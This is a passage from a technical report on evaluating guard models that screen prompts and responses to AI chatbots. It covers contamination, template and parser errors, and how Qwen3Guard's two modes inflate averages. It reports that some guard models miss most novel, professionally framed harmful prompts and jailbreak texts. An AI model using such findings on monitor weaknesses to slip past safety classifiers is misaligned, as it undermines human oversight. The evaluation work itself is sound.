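Young then split the results by source. About 1,300 prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most placed a questionable request in a plausible professional or personal setting. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop of any model. Young suggested that contamination might be part of the reason.

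These accuracies combine harmful and harmless prompts, in different proportions for the two groups. Young's table of sources lists 1,545 prompts, which is 100 too many, but the counts in the error table fit the published accuracies. Those counts imply that the public group has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new group has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. Harmless prompts therefore make up 38% of the public group but only 7% of the new group. A guard model that lets almost everything through will score much higher on the public group, even if it catches public and new attacks at the same rate.

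The published figures are enough to calculate, within a narrow range, the share of harmful prompts a model caught. Qwen3Guard-8B got 49 of the 145 new prompts right. Up to 10 of those 49 could be harmless prompts, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. It caught 767 harmful prompts overall, which leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or 90% to 91%. The last two columns of this table were newly calculated in the same way. The tenth model is missing because Young gave no separate scores for it.

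| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
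| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the recalculation, but Llama Guard 3 8B's reported drop of 26 points came almost entirely from the smaller share of harmless prompts. However, Llama Guard's detection rate is low enough to raise doubts about how the model was run in the test. ShieldGemma-9B's drop shrinks from 28 points to at most nine.

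Young suggested that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B might be better choices where new attacks are likely, because they had the smallest drops. Both catch more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard. But they also wrongly flag about 35% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard, so they probably catch some of the harmful ones only because they flag more prompts overall.

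### Other explanations for the drop

The new prompts may be harder than the public ones. Public harmful requests often state their purpose openly, while Young's new ones mostly hide it. Difficulty also varies widely among the public prompts. Across all ten models, the error rate ranged from 9% to 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, but was 57% for jailbreaks collected from the internet. Developers could have trained on either, so large differences in error rates can arise without contamination.

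Some of the labels are disputable too. Young's published examples include emotional appeals for an exception to a shop's refund rules, and questions that a student or a cautious householder might ask. The study mostly counts letting such prompts through as an error. Qwen3Guard's policy doesn't cover refunds, and under that policy "safe" is a reasonable answer. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but they may not have been applying the rules Qwen3Guard had learned. Young withheld the full set of new prompts to prevent misuse, so readers can't count how many have disputable labels.

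The new prompts also reflect one author's choices. Just over half use one of two framings, academic research or corporate business, so a model that handles either one poorly would do badly on dozens of prompts. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed.

The sample is small, so the margin of error is about eight points. That can't explain a drop of more than 50 points, but it makes the order of the models on new prompts uncertain. The prompt template probably didn't cause the drop either, since Qwen3Guard's accuracy barely changed when Young varied the template.

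Young concedes that the results can't prove contamination. They do show that a guard model can catch nine in ten harmful prompts from public collections but only about a third of another set that someone considers harmful, and that gap is a reason for operators to worry whatever its cause.

### Leaving out whole datasets

A model can do much worse on unfamiliar text even if it has never seen a test item. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this for detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. These classifiers are not finished guard models like Qwen3Guard, but they need little enough compute to be retrained many times.

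In ordinary cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the data, divides it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the tester trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one.

Fomin scored both by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. With signals from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

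The drop varied widely across datasets. On one collection of prompt injections, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test split but 69.1% when Fomin left the collection out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two accuracies in each pair come from somewhat different samples, so small differences mean little.

One likely reason for the drop is that the classifiers partly learn to recognise datasets. Fomin trained another classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising that a prompt came from one of them is enough to label it correctly. But the drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and Fomin doesn't claim to have proved the cause. A search found no malicious prompts that appeared in more than one dataset,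 so copied attacks don't explain the drop.

Leaving one dataset out of training is not enough if a very similar one stays in. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The classifiers caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin removed one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when Fomin removed both. A tester who leaves BeaverTails out of a guard model's training should therefore also leave out SafeRLHF and probably Aegis, which overlap with it.

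The method is difficult to apply to guard models because policy mismatch can lower the score on a left-out dataset and because the tester has to control the training. The developers of a new guard model control its training, but only Alibaba could retrain Qwen3Guard from scratch with one dataset left out.

### Training the baselines on the same data

Outsiders can train the released Qwen3Guard further on the same data as the new model. If the new model still performs better, its training data alone can't explain the difference.

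Mo and colleagues did this for RouteGuard. They collected 32,460 items from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and S-Eval, and relabelled them under a single policy. Three language models labelled every item, and people settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. The researchers set aside all of ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. They used 80% of the remaining items to train RouteGuard and the baselines, and the other 20% to test them. The table gives F1 scores.

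| Guard model | As released, familiar datasets | After further training, familiar datasets | After further training, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 79.0 | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.2 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.6 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| RouteGuard-8B | – | 91.5 | 66.3 |

RouteGuard-8B leads Qwen3Guard-8B as released by 11.3 points, but only by 0.2 points after Qwen3Guard-8B receives the same training. The smallest RouteGuard scores 88.7, below the 89.8 of the smallest Qwen3Guard after training. Mo and colleagues themselves say that RouteGuard's main advantage is in naming the category of harm rather than separating safe from unsafe.

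Further training also nearly eliminates the differences between the older models. The eight baselines that the researchers trained further scored between 25.2 and 80.2 as released, and between 89.8 and 91.4 afterwards. On familiar datasets, the training data mattered far more than the choice of model. Further training teaches a model both the policy and the style of the text, and we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

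The models rank very differently on the left-out datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.3 to 36.9, while Llama Guard 3 8B nearly matched RouteGuard. Scores probably fell overall in part because unsafe prompts are less common in these datasets; most ToxicChat prompts are safe. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%. But the lower share of unsafe prompts can't explain why Qwen3Guard-8B did so much worse than Llama Guard on the same items.

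The further training may have damaged Qwen3Guard's ability to handle other text. In Qwen's own tests, the released 8B model scored between 68.8 and 82.8 on these two datasets, depending on the mode. Those tests used the original labels, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and Mo and colleagues don't report the released model's score on their left-out data. A fair table would include each baseline both as released and after further training, on familiar and left-out datasets. The released version is what operators can download today, and a comparison with the retrained version would show whether the new method adds anything beyond its data.

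### New and private test items

A proper test for contamination needs new items that differ from the old ones only in being new. The tester would collect both from the same kind of source, mix them so that annotators can't tell which are new, and have the same people label them all under the same policy. The tester would also run a control model known not to have trained on the old items. If the control also does worse on the new items, they are harder, and only the amount by which the suspected model's drop exceeds the control's points to contamination.

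Young's data allows a rough version of this, with WildGuard as the control. WildGuard's detection of harmful prompts fell by about 39 to 48 points and Qwen3Guard's by 53 to 62. Most of the drop is therefore common to both models, which fits the view that the new prompts are harder or follow different rules. Qwen3Guard's detection fell by a further 6 to 23 points. However, WildGuard is a poor control because it may have trained on some of the same public jailbreaks.

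*GuardNet* (2026), a paper on prompt-attack detectors, shows how misleading unmatched test items can be. A detector from the company ProtectAI got a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data. On a "blind" set of 200 prompts, it did worse than GuardNet's own model, which reached an AUC of only 0.747. *GuardNet* attributes this to contamination, but a detector with no contamination could show the same drop, because the blind set comes from JailbreakBench, which tests for harmful requests, while ProtectAI's detector looks for prompt injections. When Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector on plain harmful requests, it caught none of them. JailbreakBench is also one of the sets that Young counted as public, so whether a set is "blind" depends on the model.

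Keeping a test set private prevents developers from training on it later. This is easier with open models such as Qwen3Guard, because the tester can run them without sending the prompts to another company. However, nobody else can check the labels in a private test set.

A vendor can see its own private test set, such as Qwen's PolST, even though its rivals can't. An outside body that keeps its own test items avoids that problem. Even a reserved set needs to be checked for overlap with the training data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers tried to remove copies of one reserved set while building their training data, but they left that set out of the final scan, so they don't know how many copies remained.

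## Running the rival's model correctly

Clean test items are little help if the tester runs the rival's model incorrectly. A guard model requires a particular input format and writes its label in a particular format. A mistake in formatting the input or reading the label can lower the model's score by many points without producing an error message.

### How far published scores differ

Qwen's developers and the YuFeng-XGuard team both tested Qwen3Guard on twelve English test sets with the same names. For Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, the F1 scores they report agree to within a point on seven test sets and differ by 2.4 to 20.4 points on the other five.

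The table covers five of the twelve sets. In each cell, the first score comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and the second from *YuFeng-XGuard*.

| Guard model | SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | Aegis, prompts | BeaverTails, responses | SafeRLHF, responses | XSTest, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 99.5 / 99.5 | 91.4 / 88.7 | 86.6 / 86.5 | 70.5 / 90.9 | 92.1 / 82.2 |
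| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 97.4 / 97.4 | 76.0 / 81.8 | 85.5 / 85.4 | 64.2 / 93.7 | 93.7 / 89.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.5 / 99.5 | 89.4 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 83.8 | 64.2 / 92.6 | 94.7 / 91.7 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 90.3 / 89.6 | 79.5 / 81.0 | 63.3 / 90.0 | 63.4 / 35.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.5 / 99.5 | 71.5 / 77.8 | 67.9 / 67.7 | 45.2 / 88.9 | 89.8 / 92.6 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 83.7 / 95.7 | 70.3 / 79.8 | 62.4 / 70.1 | 44.2 / 70.0 | 86.3 / 77.3 |

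If two teams report different scores for every model on a test set, they probably used different items or labels. If only one model's score differs, they probably ran that model differently.

Every model scores at least 20 points higher on SafeRLHF in the YuFeng team's test than in Qwen's, and the two teams probably drew different samples. A larger share of unsafe responses would raise F1, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it would also favour strict mode by making its extra false alarms matter less. Strict mode scores 6.3 points higher than loose mode in Qwen's test, so it should also score higher in the YuFeng team's test, but there it scores 2.8 points lower. The responses or their labels must therefore differ in some other way. SafeRLHF's makers graded harmful responses by severity, and leaving out the mildest ones would make the test easier, especially for permissive models.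 That would fit the results, but neither team describes its selection in enough detail to check. Qwen's developers write only that they "generally follow the settings of WildGuard".

On Aegis, the permissive models gain four to ten points in the YuFeng team's test, and the strict ones lose up to three. We would expect this if the team counted fewer of the ambiguous "Needs Caution" prompts as unsafe, but the paper doesn't give its rule for counting them.

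ShieldGemma is the model most likely to have been tested differently in the two reports. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so testers don't have to choose a label rule. The other models in the table have identical scores in both reports, but ShieldGemma caught about 72 of the prompts in Qwen's test and about 92 in the YuFeng team's (calculated here from the F1 scores). ShieldGemma takes a written policy as part of its input, and the YuFeng team used the one in Google's paper. Qwen's description of its baselines doesn't mention a policy. A different policy or threshold could explain the gap.

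The XSTest results are harder to explain. PolyGuard loses 28 points there, but its scores on the four response sets other than XSTest and SafeRLHF match to within two points, so the YuFeng team probably didn't use a wrong template throughout. PolyGuard's XSTest score of 35.2 is close to the 29.8 that a program would get by flagging every response in the Allen Institute for AI's set, where 78 of the 446 are harmful. The YuFeng team may have used different responses, but that is a guess.

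### Exact model version

Some software chooses one of the six Qwen3Guard models for the tester. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* wrapper, for example, loads the smallest generative model by default. A tester who meant to run the largest might not notice from English results, because the two differ by only 1.9 points on average in Qwen's English tests, for both prompts and responses. The gap is wider on the multilingual prompts in RTP-LX, where the smallest model averages 74.8 and the largest 85.0.

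Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version links to eleven quantized copies, which store the parameters at lower precision to save memory and may give slightly different labels. A results table should therefore give the full repository name, revision and numerical precision, so that readers know which copy was tested.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, propose a detector that works from a chatbot's internal signals. They compare it with four guard models, which their results table names only as "Guard A" to "Guard D". Their detector's best average is 89.3, against 87.8 for Guard D. Without the models' real names, readers can't check whether the four were current or whether the researchers ran them correctly.

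### Official chat template

A chat template is code, supplied with a model, that turns a list of messages into the exact text the model receives. Qwen3Guard's template adds the task description, safety policy, list of categories and output format, so the tester should supply only the conversation, without further instructions. If the template is missing, the model may answer the user instead of classifying the message, which produces output that can't be parsed. Or it may apply the wrong rules, which is harder to spot because the labels look normal and only the score is lower.

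Young measured the effect of templates by running five guard models on the same 1,445 prompts with each of seven templates. Six of the templates were based on the formats of particular guard models, and the seventh was a short generic instruction.

| Guard model | Accuracy with own template | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
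| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

For ShieldGemma-2B, the choice of template changes the result on about 300 prompts. Its best score would put it fourth among the ten models in Young's main test, and its worst would put it eighth. The template effect also weakens Young's finding that ShieldGemma-2B is more accurate than the larger ShieldGemma-9B, because the 7.7-point difference between them is much smaller than the effect of the template on the 2B model.

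Young takes Qwen3Guard's stable scores as a sign that it learned general ideas of harm rather than particular wording. But the scores may have been stable because Young's software applied Qwen3Guard's official chat template every time. The model would then have received its own instructions in all seven conditions, with another model's format as extra text. Young doesn't describe how the prompts were formatted in enough detail to tell whether it did.

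None of the five models scored highest with its official template. That template is still the better default, because most operators will use it. A tester shouldn't pick whichever template scores best on the test set, because that tunes the setup to the test.

### Conversation context

According to *Qwen3Guard Guardrails*, a guide from the API-management software company API7, Qwen3Guard's template selects prompt or response classification based on who wrote the last message. There is no separate setting for this. The model classifies the prompt if the last message is from the user; if it is from the assistant, the model classifies the response in light of the earlier messages and adds a line that begins "Refusal".

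If a tester sends a response without the user's prompt, the template drops everything before the first user or system message, so the model receives an empty conversation and answers "Safe" whatever the response contains. Recall and F1 are then zero, which makes the problem hard to miss, but accuracy can hide it. On the 446 XSTest responses, a model that always answered "Safe" would be right 82.5% of the time.

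If the tester instead pastes the prompt and the response into a single user message, Qwen3Guard will treat the whole text as a prompt. It may then label a harmful question followed by a polite refusal as unsafe.

Qwen's sample code for running the model on a server contains a related mistake. It builds a conversation for classifying a response but never sends it, then prints the model's answer to the previous request, which covered only the prompt. The comment below shows the correct output, but the code wouldn't produce it. A tester who built on this sample could score responses using the labels for their prompts. On WildGuardTest, even perfect prompt labels would give a response F1 of only about 55, assuming harmful responses always follow harmful prompts, compared with Qwen3Guard-8B's published score of 78.9.

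Counting the "Refusal" lines is a simple way to catch these last two errors. There should be one for every response in the test.

### Decoding settings and reasoning effort

A language model's temperature controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. vLLM's guide sets the temperature to zero for Qwen3Guard, Qwen's sample code leaves it at the default, and Young used 0.1.

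A temperature of 0.1 probably has a small effect on scores. Young ran the five models with their own formats in both the main test and the template test, and their accuracies differed by 0.1 to 0.8 points between the two. If the formats were identical, a score can change by roughly that much when a tester repeats a run. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, so a tester should set the temperature to zero where the developer allows it.

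The limit on output length can also affect results. Qwen's sample code and Young's study both allow 128 tokens, which is plenty for Qwen3Guard's two or three short lines. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may reach the limit before giving a label. Many unparseable answers of the same length are a sign of this.

Reasoning can also have a large effect on models that finish their answers. The YuFeng team tested general-purpose Qwen3 models on e-commerce moderation, with rules supplied at the time of use. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 49 with "thinking" switched off and 92 with it on, slightly above YuFeng-XGuard's 91. Precision was at least 99% either way, but recall rose from 32% to 86%, so the lower score without thinking came almost entirely from missed violations. The YuFeng team published both results and fairly noted that their own model needs less computation. Publishing only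 the result without thinking would have made Qwen3-8B look far worse than it is.

More reasoning doesn't always help. When the YuFeng team had an early version of YuFeng-XGuard explain its decision before giving a label, its average F1 on responses fell from 80.6 to 78.3. A tester should use the developer's recommended setting and report it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning effort, but the YuFeng team's description of its test setup doesn't give the level for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard.

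### Output parser and unparseable answers

The parser is the code that finds the label in a model's answer. Qwen's sample parser looks for the word "Safety", a colon and one of the three labels. If it finds no match, it returns an empty value, and the tester has to decide how to count the answer.

Simpler parsers can fail badly on this format. Every correctly formatted Qwen3Guard answer starts with the word "Safety", so a parser that searches for "safe" and ignores case will label everything safe. A parser that searches for "unsafe" and counts everything else as safe will score the model in loose mode, even if the tester didn't intend it, and the results will be close to Qwen's published loose-mode scores. A parser written for a model that answers "yes" when content is harmful could misread "Refusal: Yes" as a harmful response, causing false alarms on polite refusals.

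Some answers contain no label, and the tester has to decide how to count them. Young's figures for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, a guard model from IBM, show how much this can matter. The model blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. The remaining 37.6% presumably got answers that the parser couldn't classify. The model also blocked 25.7% of the harmless prompts, and another 8.6% presumably got unclassifiable answers. Young found that 11.1% of the model's outputs answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

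Young's accuracy scores count unclassified answers as errors. An operator has to either block or allow a message that gets such an answer, and the two choices give quite different results (new calculations from Young's figures).

| Treatment of unclassified answers | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Let through | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| Block | 87.5% | 34.3% |

If the operator blocks prompts for which Granite Guardian gives an unparseable answer, it catches a larger share of harmful prompts than the 82.0% published for Qwen3Guard-8B, but with far more false alarms. Mozilla.ai's wrapper treats unparseable answers as not safe, and API7 advises counting them as failures rather than as permission to proceed. For a benchmark, the tester should publish the number of unparseable answers and calculate the score both ways. Dropping them from the test is the worst option,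 because it removes the items on which the model failed.

### Llama Guard's 21.8%

Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in Young's study, but it had an F1 of 99.0 on HarmBench prompts in Qwen's tests. All the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so the model must have caught about 98% of them. The difference may mean that Young ran the model incorrectly.

The prompts are very different. Of Young's 935 harmful prompts, 700 are jailbreak texts, which don't always contain a harmful request. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for jailbreaks, but Llama Guard 3's lists only kinds of harmful content. The YuFeng paper also reports a much lower F1 for Llama Guard on S-Eval's attack prompts (61.7) than on SimpleSafetyTests (99.5). A low score for Llama Guard in Young's study is therefore believable.

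Llama Guard 3 8B's total is very low, though. If it caught 98 of the 100 plain harmful requests that Young took from JailbreakBench, its total would imply that it caught only 70 to 80 of the 700 jailbreak texts, or about 11%. The one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 that Young tested caught 57.6% of all the harmful prompts, although it also wrongly flagged many harmless ones. Young wrote system prompts for each model and left Llama Guard 3 8B out of the template test, so there is no direct evidence that its setup worked.

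The published figures don't show why Llama Guard's total is so low, but its score on the JailbreakBench requests alone would largely explain it. If it caught nearly all of them, the low total mainly reflects the model and its policy. If it missed most, something was probably wrong with the setup. Until someone checks, 21.8% is a poor figure to quote as Llama Guard's detection rate.

### Writing the policy for a rival

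A policy-adaptive baseline such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard needs a policy from the tester. A vendor that tests a competitor's model therefore writes the rules that model applies. A vague or badly organised policy will lower the competitor's score, and so will a clear one that differs from the rules used to label the test set.

The YuFeng team reasonably gave GPT-OSS-SafeGuard their own annotation standards, which were a better choice than an improvised paragraph. But YuFeng-XGuard had been trained on 2.8 million samples to apply its rules, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had only the text. The team also wrote that text for labelling data, so it may not suit a different model.

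The results suggest that the two models applied the standards quite differently. On OpenAI Moderation prompts, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard scored 80.5 and YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 72.3. On the set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had the lowest score of any model, 5.8, against 41.9 for YuFeng-XGuard-8B. Without that set, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's lead on prompts shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.2 (calculated for this report). Perhaps GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is bad at recognising harmless questions about dangerous subjects, or perhaps adding a sentence to the policy saying that such questions are allowed would have fixed most of the problem. We can't tell which, because the team tested only one policy text.

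Errors in the policy text usually upset the balance between precision and recall. Rules that are too broad produce false alarms, and rules that leave out a type of harm produce misses. But a weak model can also produce false alarms or misses with a good policy, so the balance alone doesn't identify the cause.

The tester could run the rival with the vendor's policy and again with each test set's published rules, and report both scores. If the vendor tried several wordings for its own model, the rival should get as many attempts, on items outside the test set. The paper or its appendix should include the exact wording given to the rival, so that the rival's developers can object to it. It would be even better for the vendor to ask those developers to write it.

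### Reproduce the published score first

Testers would catch most of these errors if they reproduced the developer's published score for the baseline before comparing it with anything else.

SimpleSafetyTests is a good first check of prompt classification because it is small and its items leave little room for disagreement. The tester also needs a set with safe prompts. Response classification needs a separate check because it uses a different form of input. For Qwen3Guard, BeaverTails would do if the tester uses the same 3,021 responses. On that set, the YuFeng team came within 0.1 points of Qwen's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model in both modes. With the same items and a temperature of zero, a gap of more than about a point needs an explanation.

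A dataset's name may not identify exactly which items were tested. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* page lists an F1 of 96.9 on "wildguardmix" but doesn't specify the dataset revision. In Qwen's report, no version of Qwen3Guard scores above 88.9 on WildGuardTest prompts, so model size can't explain the difference. Mozilla.ai probably used different items, so a tester who tried to match its score on WildGuardTest would look for a mistake that didn't exist.

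Developers' own tables can also be wrong. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives two scores for the 4-billion-parameter model in strict mode on WildGuardTest prompts, 85.6 in the main results and 88.4 in a later table. The YuFeng team got 87.8, which suggests the higher score is correct. If so, the model's published average of 89.3 should be 89.7.

If the scores still don't match after the tester has checked the items and the setup, the tester should ask the developer. If the cause is still unknown, the tester should say so and publish both scores. A new model's lead over the baseline means little if it is smaller than the unexplained difference between those two scores.

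## Converting labels and setting thresholds

Test sets have two labels, and precision, recall and F1 require a yes-or-no answer for every item. But Qwen3Guard has three labels, and some other guard models output a number. Even a tester who runs a rival's model correctly therefore has to choose a mode or threshold to decide which outputs count as "unsafe" before calculating any score, and that choice can determine which model comes first.

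### From three labels to two

The conversion is easiest to see on SimpleSafetyTests, because all 100 of its prompts are harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard-8B an F1 of 99.5 on this set in strict mode and 97.4 in loose mode. Those scores imply that the model labelled 95 prompts "unsafe", four "controversial" and one "safe". Strict mode counts the four "controversial" prompts as caught, while loose mode counts them as missed.

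On a test set that also has safe items, strict mode can add false alarms as well as correct flags. F1 equals twice the number of correctly flagged items, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items. Suppose switching from loose to strict mode flags *k* more items, the controversial ones, and the test set labels a share *q* of them unsafe. This adds 2*qk* to the numerator and *k* to the denominator, so F1 rises only if *q* is more than half the loose-mode F1.

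On Aegis, switching to strict mode raises Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 from 76.0 to 91.4, so more than 38% of the prompts it called controversial must have unsafe labels. On ToxicChat, the same switch lowers its F1 from 82.8 to 68.9, so fewer than 42% of the prompts it called controversial there must have unsafe labels.

### Qwen's average for English prompts

Qwen's developers tested their models on seven sets of English prompts. The strict and loose averages in this table are new calculations from their scores, and the last column has the averages they published.

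| Guard model | Strict mode on all sets | Loose mode on all sets | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 85.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | – | – | 87.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | – | – | 85.8 |

The published averages for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode scored higher on each test set. Qwen's developers disclose this in a footnote and underline the scores they used. For the 8B model, they used loose mode on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and strict mode on the other five sets.

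PolyGuard has only one output, so its average is the mean of its seven scores. Qwen3Guard-8B's average is 3.0 points higher when it uses the better mode for each set, but 0.7 or 0.8 points lower when it uses the same mode throughout. Fixing the mode lowers the smallest Qwen3Guard's average even more. Its published average is higher than PolyGuard's, although PolyGuard has more than ten times as many parameters. In either fixed mode, it scores below both PolyGuard and WildGuard, but still above several other models with seven billion parameters or more.

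Qwen3Guard-8B's lead on English responses doesn't depend on this choice. The model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, compared with a published 83.9. WildGuard, its closest rival, averages 79.9. The two modes mostly give similar scores on responses, so picking the better one adds little.

### Is it fair to pick the better mode?

Qwen's developers argue that a guard model with a single binary output is at a disadvantage when test sets differ in strictness. An operator knows how strict its own rules are and would set Qwen3Guard to match. On this view, the score from the better mode for each test set approximates what a sensible operator would get.

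On the two sets where loose mode scored higher, Qwen3Guard-8B averages about 82 in that mode, against 78.3 for the best rival, NemoGuard. On the other five sets, it averages 93.2 in strict mode, against 92.7 for the best rival there, PolyGuard. An operator with permissive rules would therefore gain nearly four points by choosing Qwen3Guard-8B, and one with strict rules about half a point. These two comparisons, which are also new calculations, are more useful to an operator than the overall average of 90.0, which mixes the two modes.

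Chance alone does not explain the gain Qwen's developers got by picking the better mode from test scores. Picking this way usually inflates the result a little, because random variation favours one mode or the other. But the entire gain over strict mode comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, where the modes differ by 13.9 and 12.5 points. A few hundred separate items from each source would almost certainly have led to the same choices.

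The bigger problem is that only Qwen3Guard could be scored with the better of two modes on each test set. To measure the effect of the "controversial" label, Qwen's developers trained the 4B model with and without it. Without the label, the model averages 85.8 on English prompts. With it, the model averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set. The label therefore improved the average prompt score only when the mode could be chosen separately for each set. On responses, strict mode alone did bring a gain, from 82.2 to 83.1.

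Other models could probably benefit from a similar adjustment. PolyGuard is an open language model, so a tester can read the probability it gives to each label and set a more permissive threshold for permissive test sets. To match Qwen3Guard-8B's 90.0, PolyGuard would need a total of 21 more points across the seven sets, or 10.5 each on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Qwen3Guard-8B gained more than that on both by switching modes. Nobody has published PolyGuard's scores with an adjusted threshold, so we don't know whether it would match Qwen3Guard-8B.

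Even with two unrelated models, taking the better score on each prompt set raises the average. PolyGuard and NemoGuard together reach 88.6 this way, although neither averages more than 87.0 alone.

In a fair test, the tester would choose Qwen3Guard's mode using data outside the test set and have the same opportunity to adjust every other model. If the tester can't adjust a rival, they should use one mode of Qwen3Guard throughout or report results on strict and permissive test sets separately.

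### Four ways to report the two modes

Later papers don't follow Qwen's convention. The next table shows Qwen3Guard-8B's scores on two tests under four conventions, with PolyGuard for comparison. The English scores come from Qwen's tests, and the scores for RTP-LX, the multilingual set, come from *YuFeng-XGuard*.

| Convention | Used for | Seven English prompt sets | RTP-LX prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
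| Better mode for each test set | Qwen3Guard's release | 90.0 | 84.8 |
| Both modes, in separate rows | YuFeng-XGuard | 86.2 and 86.3 | 84.8 and 48.9 |
| Mean of the two modes | Shieldstral | 86.3 | 66.9 |
| Strict mode only | PGuard | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| PolyGuard, single output | – | 87.0 | 79.5 |

Reporting strict and loose modes in separate rows is the most informative convention, because readers can apply any of the others themselves. For example, on YuFeng-XGuard's ten prompt sets, PolyGuard averages 79.4, ahead of Qwen3Guard-8B in both strict mode (77.7) and loose mode (78.1). Using the better mode for each set would raise Qwen3Guard-8B's average to 81.9, above PolyGuard but still below YuFeng-XGuard-8B at 82.8. Qwen's seven prompt sets produce the same reversal between PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B.

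The mean, which Mistral used when it tested *Shieldstral*, weights both modes equally, so the tester doesn't have to pick one. It makes little difference on the English prompt average, where the modes are almost tied. On RTP-LX prompts, however, it gives Qwen3Guard-8B about 67, well below PolyGuard's 79.5, although strict mode alone beats PolyGuard by more than five points. No operator who had tried both modes on similar prompts would choose the one that scores 48.9. The mean doesn't match any setting the model has, and it lowers Qwen3Guard's score most where one mode is clearly wrong for the job.

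The gap between modes also varies by language. In Qwen's RTP-LX results, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode on English prompts. Averaged over 30 less common languages, it scores 83.9 and 43.9. The model apparently labels many more harmful prompts "controversial" in those languages, so an operator who chose loose mode after testing in English would miss far more harmful prompts in them.

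The better mode can differ between prompts and responses even within one dataset. YuFeng-XGuard's developers found that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode on RTP-LX responses, while strict mode scored higher on RTP-LX prompts.

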